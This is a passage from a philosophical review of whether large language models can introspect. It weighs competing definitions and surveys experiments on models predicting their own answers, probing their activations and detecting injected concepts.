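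| What the third party has | When it can match a correct self-report |
|---|---|
| The input and output texts | When the texts reveal the state |
| Permission to question the model many times | When the state shows in its answers |
| A probe attached to the activations | When the probe can read the state |
| An exact copy and the same input | When the state depends only on the model and its input |

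Under any definition that compares a system with outsiders, the system could stop introspecting without changing at all. If someone invented an accurate probe tomorrow that needed little computation, some models might no longer qualify. Yet if a brain scanner could identify Ana's beliefs more accurately than she could, we would probably say that she was still introspecting. Song and colleagues accept that their definition doesn't fit every intuition, and it suits an engineer who has to decide whether to ask a model about its states or examine them. But it defines how useful a system's self-reports are to other people, more than a way in which the system knows itself.

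### Whose state is it?

Zakharova argues, for a different reason, that a causal link between state and report isn't enough for introspection. Introspection gives a thinker knowledge of *herself*, so there has to be a thinker, and she has to know the state as her own.

Zakharova's first condition is a subject that persists over time, because introspection takes time. Following Jonathan Birch, she argues that each step of a conversation with a language model is a separate event, which may involve different parts of the network running in different data centres. A written record of the conversation connects the steps, and the system rereads it at each one. Derek Parfit thought that a person persists through the right kind of causal connections between psychological states, such as memories and lasting beliefs. Zakharova doesn't think that rereading a record is the right kind of connection. A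 model that uses the word "I" may be like a fictional character with a diary, who can't introspect because the character doesn't exist, however introspective the diary sounds.

Zakharova accepts that models have rich internal representations, and her argument is compatible with this. But the steps are linked by more than the written record, because the model's trained connections stay the same throughout. A standing belief, if a model can have one, might consist in dispositions that depend on those connections. It is also unclear why introspection should need a subject that lasts. A man with severe amnesia who relies on a notebook to follow a conversation can still know that he has a headache now. Zakharova recognises that a subject that exists for only a moment might still introspect, so she doesn't rest her case on this condition.

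Her second condition is *immunity to error through misidentification*. Ana may be wrong about whether she is hungry or just anxious. But if she feels hungry in the usual way, she can't sensibly think, in Shoemaker's words, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" By contrast, if she sees a torn coat reflected in a shop window and thinks "my coat is torn", she can be right that somebody's coat is torn but wrong about whose, because the reflection may be another customer's.

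Philosophers disagree about where this immunity comes from. Shoemaker thought a mental state directly causes the person who has it to believe that she has it, so she never has to identify anyone. Evans thought the immunity comes from the kind of information she uses. When Ana feels her arm move, the information is about her own arm from the start, and she needs no further belief about whose arm it is.

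According to Léa Salje, whom Zakharova cites, patients who feel that someone else's thoughts have entered their minds are failing to recognise a thought of their own. They are therefore not counterexamples to the immunity, which covers only the opposite mistake of ascribing someone else's state to oneself.

Zakharova argues that a model judging its temperature from a sentence has no such immunity. She compares it to a person who writes a paragraph about elephants, rereads it and concludes from its muddled style that the writer was anxious. The conclusion would be just as reasonable if someone else had written the paragraph. Comșa and Shanahan note that engineers could give one model the record of another model's conversation, and that it would continue as if the conversation were its own. They therefore asked the model for both the sentence and the judgement in a single response. This makes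 the model less likely to judge text it didn't write, but it would still be relying on text that something else could have written.

This is a strong objection to the temperature example, but Byrne's rule shows why it doesn't extend to every report that rests on public information. When Ana goes from "the shop is closed" to "I believe that the shop is closed", her premise is public information that Ben could have given her. Yet she can't be right that somebody believes it and wrong about whether she does, because whoever draws the conclusion believes the premise. A machine with beliefs could have the same immunity to this error. Text about elephants leaves room for misidentification because the model uses it as evidence of *somebody's* state.

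Immunity also would not make a system's reports more accurate. Ana could always be right about whose state she was describing and still often mistake anxiety for hunger. Immunity is therefore more relevant to peculiar access than to privileged access.

### Monitoring and self-regulation

Zakharova's third objection is to Kammerer and Frankish's definition. A heating system might have a thermostat in every room. The thermostats exchange readings, adjust the radiators and send reports to the owner's phone, and software learns what temperature the owner likes at night. The system monitors its own states and uses the information to control what it does, but it doesn't introspect. Neither does the human immune system, which also regulates itself. Zakharova concludes that introspection must involve more than self-monitoring, and that the definition doesn't specify what else it involves.

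Kammerer and Frankish can answer that room temperatures aren't mental states. Zakharova replies that the mechanism could be the same whether the states were mental or not. She adds that if the thermostats' readings happened to match a person's mental states closely, that person could, under the definition, introspect by looking at the readings.

The first reply isn't convincing. The same thermometer can measure the temperature of soup or of a patient, but only the second measurement can reveal a fever. Introspection might similarly be an ordinary kind of monitoring directed at mental states. The second reply is better, because someone who consults thermostats to learn about her own mind closely resembles the scientist with the brain scans. Kammerer and Frankish say that the scientist isn't introspecting, but she does represent her own mental states and could use what she learns to decide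 what to do next, so they need a reason for excluding her. If the reason is that her information passes through the outside world, they need a condition on how the information reaches her, which their definition was supposed to leave open.

### Is privileged access enough?

Singh and colleagues agree with Song and colleagues that introspection requires privileged access, by which they mean that a report must depend on internal states in a way that no one could predict from the input alone. (They must have in mind someone who lacks a copy of the model, since the activations of an undisturbed model depend entirely on the model and its input.) But Singh and colleagues argue that the report must also come from a representation of one of the system's own states. They call this second-order computation. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also includes such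 representations among its criteria.

Singh and colleagues start from the fact that a language model does everything by computing with its activations. If it classifies a film review as hostile, its answer depends on its internal states, but the answer is about the review, and nobody thinks the model has introspected. They compare the difference between using internal states and introspecting on them to a difference between computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values stored in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

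They also imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations at some layer become unusually large. If tampering always made the activations large, the rule would detect it reliably, and its reports would depend on the system's internal states. But the rule would no more monitor those states than the metal strip in an old thermostat monitors the room's temperature. The strip bends as the room warms, but calling it a representation of the temperature adds little to our understanding of how it works.

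Singh and colleagues don't have a test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They suggest three kinds of evidence that would support it without proving it:

1. The supposed representation responds to the right range of cases. If it means "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to several kinds of abnormality.
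2. The rest of the system uses it as information about its own processing, for example by giving more cautious answers.
3. It follows what it is supposed to represent and not just a common sign of it. Researchers could make the activations large without tampering, or tamper without making them large, and see which of the two the reports follow.

*Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) likewise argues that measures of introspection must distinguish it from first-order processes and from response biases, such as a habit of saying yes.

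The second kind of evidence is very close to Kammerer and Frankish's requirement that the information be available for controlling behaviour. That requirement looked too weak in the heating system example, but it excludes a rule that only prints a sentence.

Even on a reliabilist account, the printing rule isn't enough for knowledge, although its reports are true and come from a reliable process. Reliabilists treat knowledge as a kind of *belief*, and a printed sentence needn't express one. A fire alarm that plays a recording of "there is a fire" doesn't know that there is a fire. If the system did form the belief that someone had altered its activations, and reliably did so only when someone had, a reliabilist would have a good case for saying that it knew. The system would then also represent its own state, so Singh and colleagues might not disagree.

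A follower of Byrne has a more serious objection. Singh and colleagues discuss a model that predicts its own answer to a question by working out the answer internally and then reporting it. They say this could give the model privileged access, because an outsider can't see the answer in the question, but that it involves nothing second-order. Yet this process is close to the transparency method. When Ana uses that method, she forms a belief about another of her beliefs, but on Byrne's account she doesn't form it by inspecting that other belief.

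Singh and colleagues can reply that their argument targets only the claim that language models have a special capacity to inspect their own activations, like the one that Armstrong, and also Nichols and Stich, describe in people. They set aside the views of Carruthers and Byrne, which they consider easier for a machine to satisfy. But if Byrne is right about people, a model that failed Singh and colleagues' second condition might lack only something that Ana also lacks.

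## Tests of self-knowledge in animals and language models

Animals can't report their thoughts, so researchers offer them a choice that they should make differently if they know their own state of mind. Robert Hampton did this in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001). His monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. On some trials they could decline this memory test and take a less attractive but certain reward. They scored higher on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they couldn't avoid, which suggests that they tended to decline when they had forgotten the picture.

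Peter Carruthers replied in 2008 that this choice requires no knowledge of one's own mind. A monkey that remembers the picture well is strongly inclined to try the match, and a monkey that barely remembers it is only weakly inclined. If the certain reward outweighs weak inclinations, the monkey will decline at the right times without representing its own memory. Ana might likewise phone the shop because she isn't sure it is open, without thinking about her own uncertainty. According to Singh and colleagues, this dispute advanced only when researchers could combine behavioural evidence with evidence from the brain.

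Language models pose the opposite problem, since they readily talk about themselves whether or not they have any self-knowledge. Researchers therefore compare a model's reports with something else, such as another model's predictions or a state the researchers have planted in the model.

### Predicting one's own answers

Suppose Ben asks Ana what the second letter of her answer would be if he asked her to name an animal. She can imagine the question, think of "cat" and answer "a". In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) put questions like this to language models. In one example, the model has to give the second character of what it would write after the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would continue with "Fuji" should answer "u". The researchers then gave the model the unfinished sentence separately to see what it wrote. The models had to predict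 their answers without writing out any reasoning.

At first the models did about as well as someone who always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then *finetuned* each model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case 30,000 correct answers about its own behaviour. They finetuned a second model on the same number of examples about the first model's behaviour. If the first model learned about itself only from the examples, the second should have learned just as much. But each model predicted itself better, on sets of questions that neither had seen in training:

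| Model whose answers they tried to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (from Meta) | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o (from OpenAI) | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, so Llama's advantage in predicting itself can't come from being better at such questions generally. More examples wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at around 35%. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

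In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed how a model behaved and checked whether its predictions of its own behaviour changed too. They finetuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. Where GPT-4o's answers changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. The predictions were still not very accurate, but a model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old answers.

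Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its answer internally and then identifies the answer's second letter, much as Ana does. This would explain why models failed to predict the main character of a story they would write, or how long a reply would be, since a model can't compute a whole story internally before it answers. The advantage also disappeared when predicting whether a model would switch its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

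Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for the same advantage in models without special training, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. They used four tasks:

1. The model predicts a particular word of its reply, such as the fifth.
2. It predicts how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length.
3. It reads one of its own replies and says which of five wordings of a question produced it.
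4. It writes clues to a secret word, from which a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real advantage, a difference at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). But the clue task is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Nearly every model scored above 90% on it, and a copy may guess the word because it has the same associations as the model that wrote the clues, which requires no self-knowledge.

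Naphade and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2 has access to its own long-term behaviour. They asked it to resolve dilemmas immediately, to resolve them after reasoning, and to predict immediately what it would decide after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its reasoned decisions than its immediate decisions were. However, asking for a prediction may just have made it consider the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, supports this. When that model predicted its decision, it spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma, which the researchers conjecture led to a broader analysis. If so, the model did better by thinking more about the dilemma, as Evans would expect, without needing to examine itself.

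### Telling self-knowledge from similarity

Ben could use Ana's method to predict her answer, by noticing which animal comes to his own mind. He would be right as often as he and Ana think alike, so the method works best for Ana herself. Similarly, a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its statements may fit its own behaviour best even if it bases them on general knowledge and has no special access to itself.

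In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether models consult their own probabilities when they answer questions about sentences. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differed slightly, one grammatical and the other not. They measured each model's preference directly, by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences, and also by asking it, for example, which was the better English sentence. If a model consults its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should match them more closely than they match the probabilities of a very similar model.

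The models mostly answered correctly, so they seem to have understood the questions. But their answers correlated only weakly with their own probabilities, never above 0.25. In the most telling comparison, between models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, a model's answers predicted the other model's probabilities about as well as its own. After controlling for how similar two models were, the researchers found that a model's answers had no extra advantage in predicting its own probabilities.

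Knowing one's own grammar might be unusually hard, so Song and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler task, choosing which of two words better continues a text. With ordinary text, a model's answers may match its probabilities simply because both are correct. To rule this out, they included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no right answer. They again found no advantage.

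This result seems to contradict Binder and colleagues, but training explains much of the difference, since their models also did little better than guessing the most common answer before finetuning. Similarity between models may explain some of the rest. Binder and colleagues didn't test a model very similar to Llama, which might have predicted Llama almost as well as Llama predicted itself. Their own explanation implies this, because a model that predicts by working out its own answer will be right about any model that would answer the same way.

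The disagreement with Naphade and colleagues is harder to resolve. They found an advantage without finetuning, but on different tasks and without controlling for similarity. They also tested several commercial models that Song and colleagues couldn't include because the companies don't release the probabilities. Song and colleagues accept that larger, closed models might succeed where theirs failed.

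### Private information

In other studies, researchers ask a model to predict something about its activations. Singh and colleagues re-examine one such study, by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who showed Llama 3.1 8B descriptions of everyday actions, such as telling a baby that you love her. Each description had one of two labels, which the researchers had calculated from the model's activations. After seeing some examples, the model labelled new descriptions more accurately than chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

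Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words of the descriptions, and it performed as well as the model or better. They then made new labels that still depended on the activations but had little to do with the descriptions' meaning. The model's accuracy dropped almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label.

The classifier resembles the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's study who matched the readers' reports without having seen the file. Here too, the match doesn't prove that the model lacked access to its activations. The failure with the new labels is also weak evidence against access, because those labels corresponded to an arbitrary pattern in the activations. Ana couldn't report an arbitrary pattern in her neurons either, and we wouldn't conclude from this that she doesn't know what she believes. But Singh and colleagues claim only,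 and correctly, that the original result doesn't establish privileged access.

A model might also contain private information about itself that it never reports. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for such information without asking the models anything about themselves. They recorded the activations of three fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, as each read a question. They trained probes to predict whether a particular model would answer correctly, using either that model's own activations or those of a different model.

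Over all the questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe that accurately predicted Llama's success would therefore usually be right about Gemma too. To separate the models, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations then gave the better prediction in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. In mathematics they gave no advantage. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, showed the same general trend.

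The difference between subjects makes sense if models store different facts but find the same mathematical problems hard. The size of the advantage is difficult to interpret, though, because Gemma fails whenever Llama succeeds on these questions. Activations that predict Llama's success are therefore misleading about Gemma, and the outsider's probe does worse than it would on an ordinary sample. Still, activations that mislead in this way must carry information specific to one model, so the result is evidence that private information exists.

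Information that a probe can extract from a model isn't yet self-knowledge, because the model may be no more able to report it than Ana is to report her early visual processing.

### Planted thoughts

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, wanted to know whether models can report states that they couldn't have learned about from any text. He requires four things of an introspective report:

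1. *Accuracy.* The report is true.
2. *Grounding.* It depends causally on the state, so that if the state had been different, the report would have been too.
3. *Internality.* This dependence doesn't run through the model's earlier output. A model that has written three sentences about bread can't show introspection by noticing that bread is on its mind.
4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers internally that it is in the state, and the report comes from this.

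The fourth criterion excludes a case in which researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about" and then writes "love" because of the stimulation. The report is true, but the model had registered nothing about its state before writing the word.

To inject a concept, Lindsey recorded a model's activations at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. While the model answered, he added the result of the subtraction to its activations at one layer. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept and reported an injection before mentioning the concept. In one failure, the model wrote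 that it detected nothing, used the word "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and only then reported an injection.

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, no publicly released version of Claude reported one. The injections did not make Claude more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which is evidence against a general bias toward saying yes. Lindsey also tried a prompt that invited Claude to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, in case it had said yes to get a chance to write about the injected concept. The success rate was still 18%.

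The ability depended heavily on the prompt, though. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept. Models that had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants reported an injected concept no more often when there was one than when there wasn't.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the studies of choice blindness. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the inserted reply, it accepted the word as intentional. It was wrong about where the word came from, but its answer suggests that it was relying on its earlier activations and not only on the text.

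### Detecting something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most effective layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers and Llama in 31.7%. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there wasn't one, though the researchers ran only 30 such trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama.

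When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" about three quarters of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". The models' wrong guesses weren't related to the injected concepts, whereas we would expect some near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean", if the models had partly detected the content. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect *that* something unusual has happened, and name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to write about that concept.

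As evidence, they stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer. Qwen still detected it about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often at the middle and later layers. Correct guesses also came later in its answers than wrong ones, as they would if the injection needed time to push the model away from "apple".

This is almost the reverse of Dretske's view that people have a privileged way of knowing what they think, but not of knowing that they think it. It is also evidence against these two models having a copying mechanism like the one Nichols and Stich propose, since a copy would keep the content.

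The result doesn't directly contradict Lindsey's, because he counted only answers that named the right concept and left open how Claude identified it. He also required Claude to report an injection before naming the concept, but Lederman and Mahowald's explanation allows for that, since Claude might first detect something unusual and then name bread because the injection is still active. They couldn't check whether this happens because they had no access to Claude's activations.

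Even detection may be less specific than it looks. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. At a layer where Qwen said yes more often about itself, it still said in 29% of its answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The higher rate for itself suggests an effect beyond a general readiness to agree, but that readiness probably accounts for part of the raw detection rate.

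Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish an injection from an ordinary influence. In their "gaslight" trials, they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had done fairly well at telling injection trials from normal ones, but they often reported an injection in gaslight trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly said nothing had happened.

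These two models therefore don't seem to detect tampering specifically. But they might detect an unusual internal state without knowing where it came from, since a strange prompt also changes a model's activations. Ana can know that she feels hot without knowing whether she has a fever or the heating is on. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could likewise fail to identify the cause of a state it detects. They agree with Lederman and Mahowald that the models respond to something unusual, and the two groups disagree mainly about whether to call that introspection.

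### Reports that share a cause with behaviour

If accuracy can't show how a model arrives at a report, researchers can look inside the model. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models to make choices on behalf of fictional characters, such as choosing a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character's hidden preferences were random weights for five features, such as noise and price. The models learned only from examples of correct choices. The researchers then asked the models to state the weights and compared these reports with the weights that best explained the models' choices.

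The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose according to the intended preferences long before it could report them accurately. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report its preferences. It couldn't have guessed the preference weights from common sense because they were random.

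Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. For each model, they measured how much each part of the newly trained network contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two tasks relied on more similar parts in accurate reporters (average similarity 0.34) than in inaccurate ones (0.08). This supports Lindsey's second criterion, since the information that guides the choices also seems to produce the reports.

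The researchers also found that the accurate 32-billion-parameter model stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than it had when its reports were inaccurate. A smaller model reported its preferences more accurately when they allowed it to store them only in its earlier layers. They speculate that the information has to arrive early enough for the mechanisms that put things into words to use it. This fits poorly with the causal-shortness account, because storing a preference earlier leaves more layers between it and the report. Here, a suitable route from preference to report seems to matter more than a short one, although the experiment wasn't designed to test that account and layers are a crude measure of causal steps.

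It is less clear that the models were reporting *their own* preferences. An actor who has learned how Hamlet would choose can describe Hamlet's tastes without having them. The researchers could also work out the weights from the models' choices alone. The study is therefore better evidence that a report can have the right cause than that a model has privileged access.

### Privileged over whom?

In Lindsey's experiment, Claude sometimes knew more than someone who could read only the conversation. Claude named the planted word 20% of the time, while such a reader, guessing from the list of 50 words, would be right 2% of the time. But the researcher who planted the word knew it for certain, and none of these studies showed that a model does better than an exact copy of itself or a good probe.

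Claude's "yes" is also more informative than its "no". Suppose half the trials contain an injection, and Claude reports it in 20% of those trials and never reports one in the rest. Its "yes" is then always right, but its "no" is right only 56% of the time (0.5 ÷ 0.9), little better than chance. Lederman and Mahowald found a possible reason for the missed injections. Even when their models answered "no", the middle layers often favoured "yes" far more than they did without an injection, but later layers suppressed it. A model's reports may therefore depend on how it was trained to talk about itself as well as on what it can detect.

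These results may not hold for newer models. Lindsey ran his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most of the open models belong to the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which Naphade and colleagues tested, and Gemma 4, on which Atkinson and colleagues repeated part of their work. Lindsey's most capable models gave his best results, but performance didn't follow capability closely among the others, so extrapolating to newer models would be risky.

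Even if a newer model succeeded every time, we still wouldn't know whether the states it reported were mental. When Lindsey injects the concept of bread, he adds a pattern of numbers that makes the model more likely to write about bread. To count as a thought or belief about bread, the pattern would have to play the right role in the model's reasoning and behaviour, and the injection experiment doesn't test whether it does.

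Success would not show that the model was conscious, either. Lindsey explicitly sets aside whether models have subjective experience. According to David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious if one has a suitable thought about being in it, so a model with real thoughts about its own mental states might have conscious states. Lederman and Mahowald mention this theory but take no position on whether their findings are of the kind it requires. Other theories allow that a system could monitor itself perfectly without feeling anything, and that an animal could be in pain even if it failed every test of self-knowledge.
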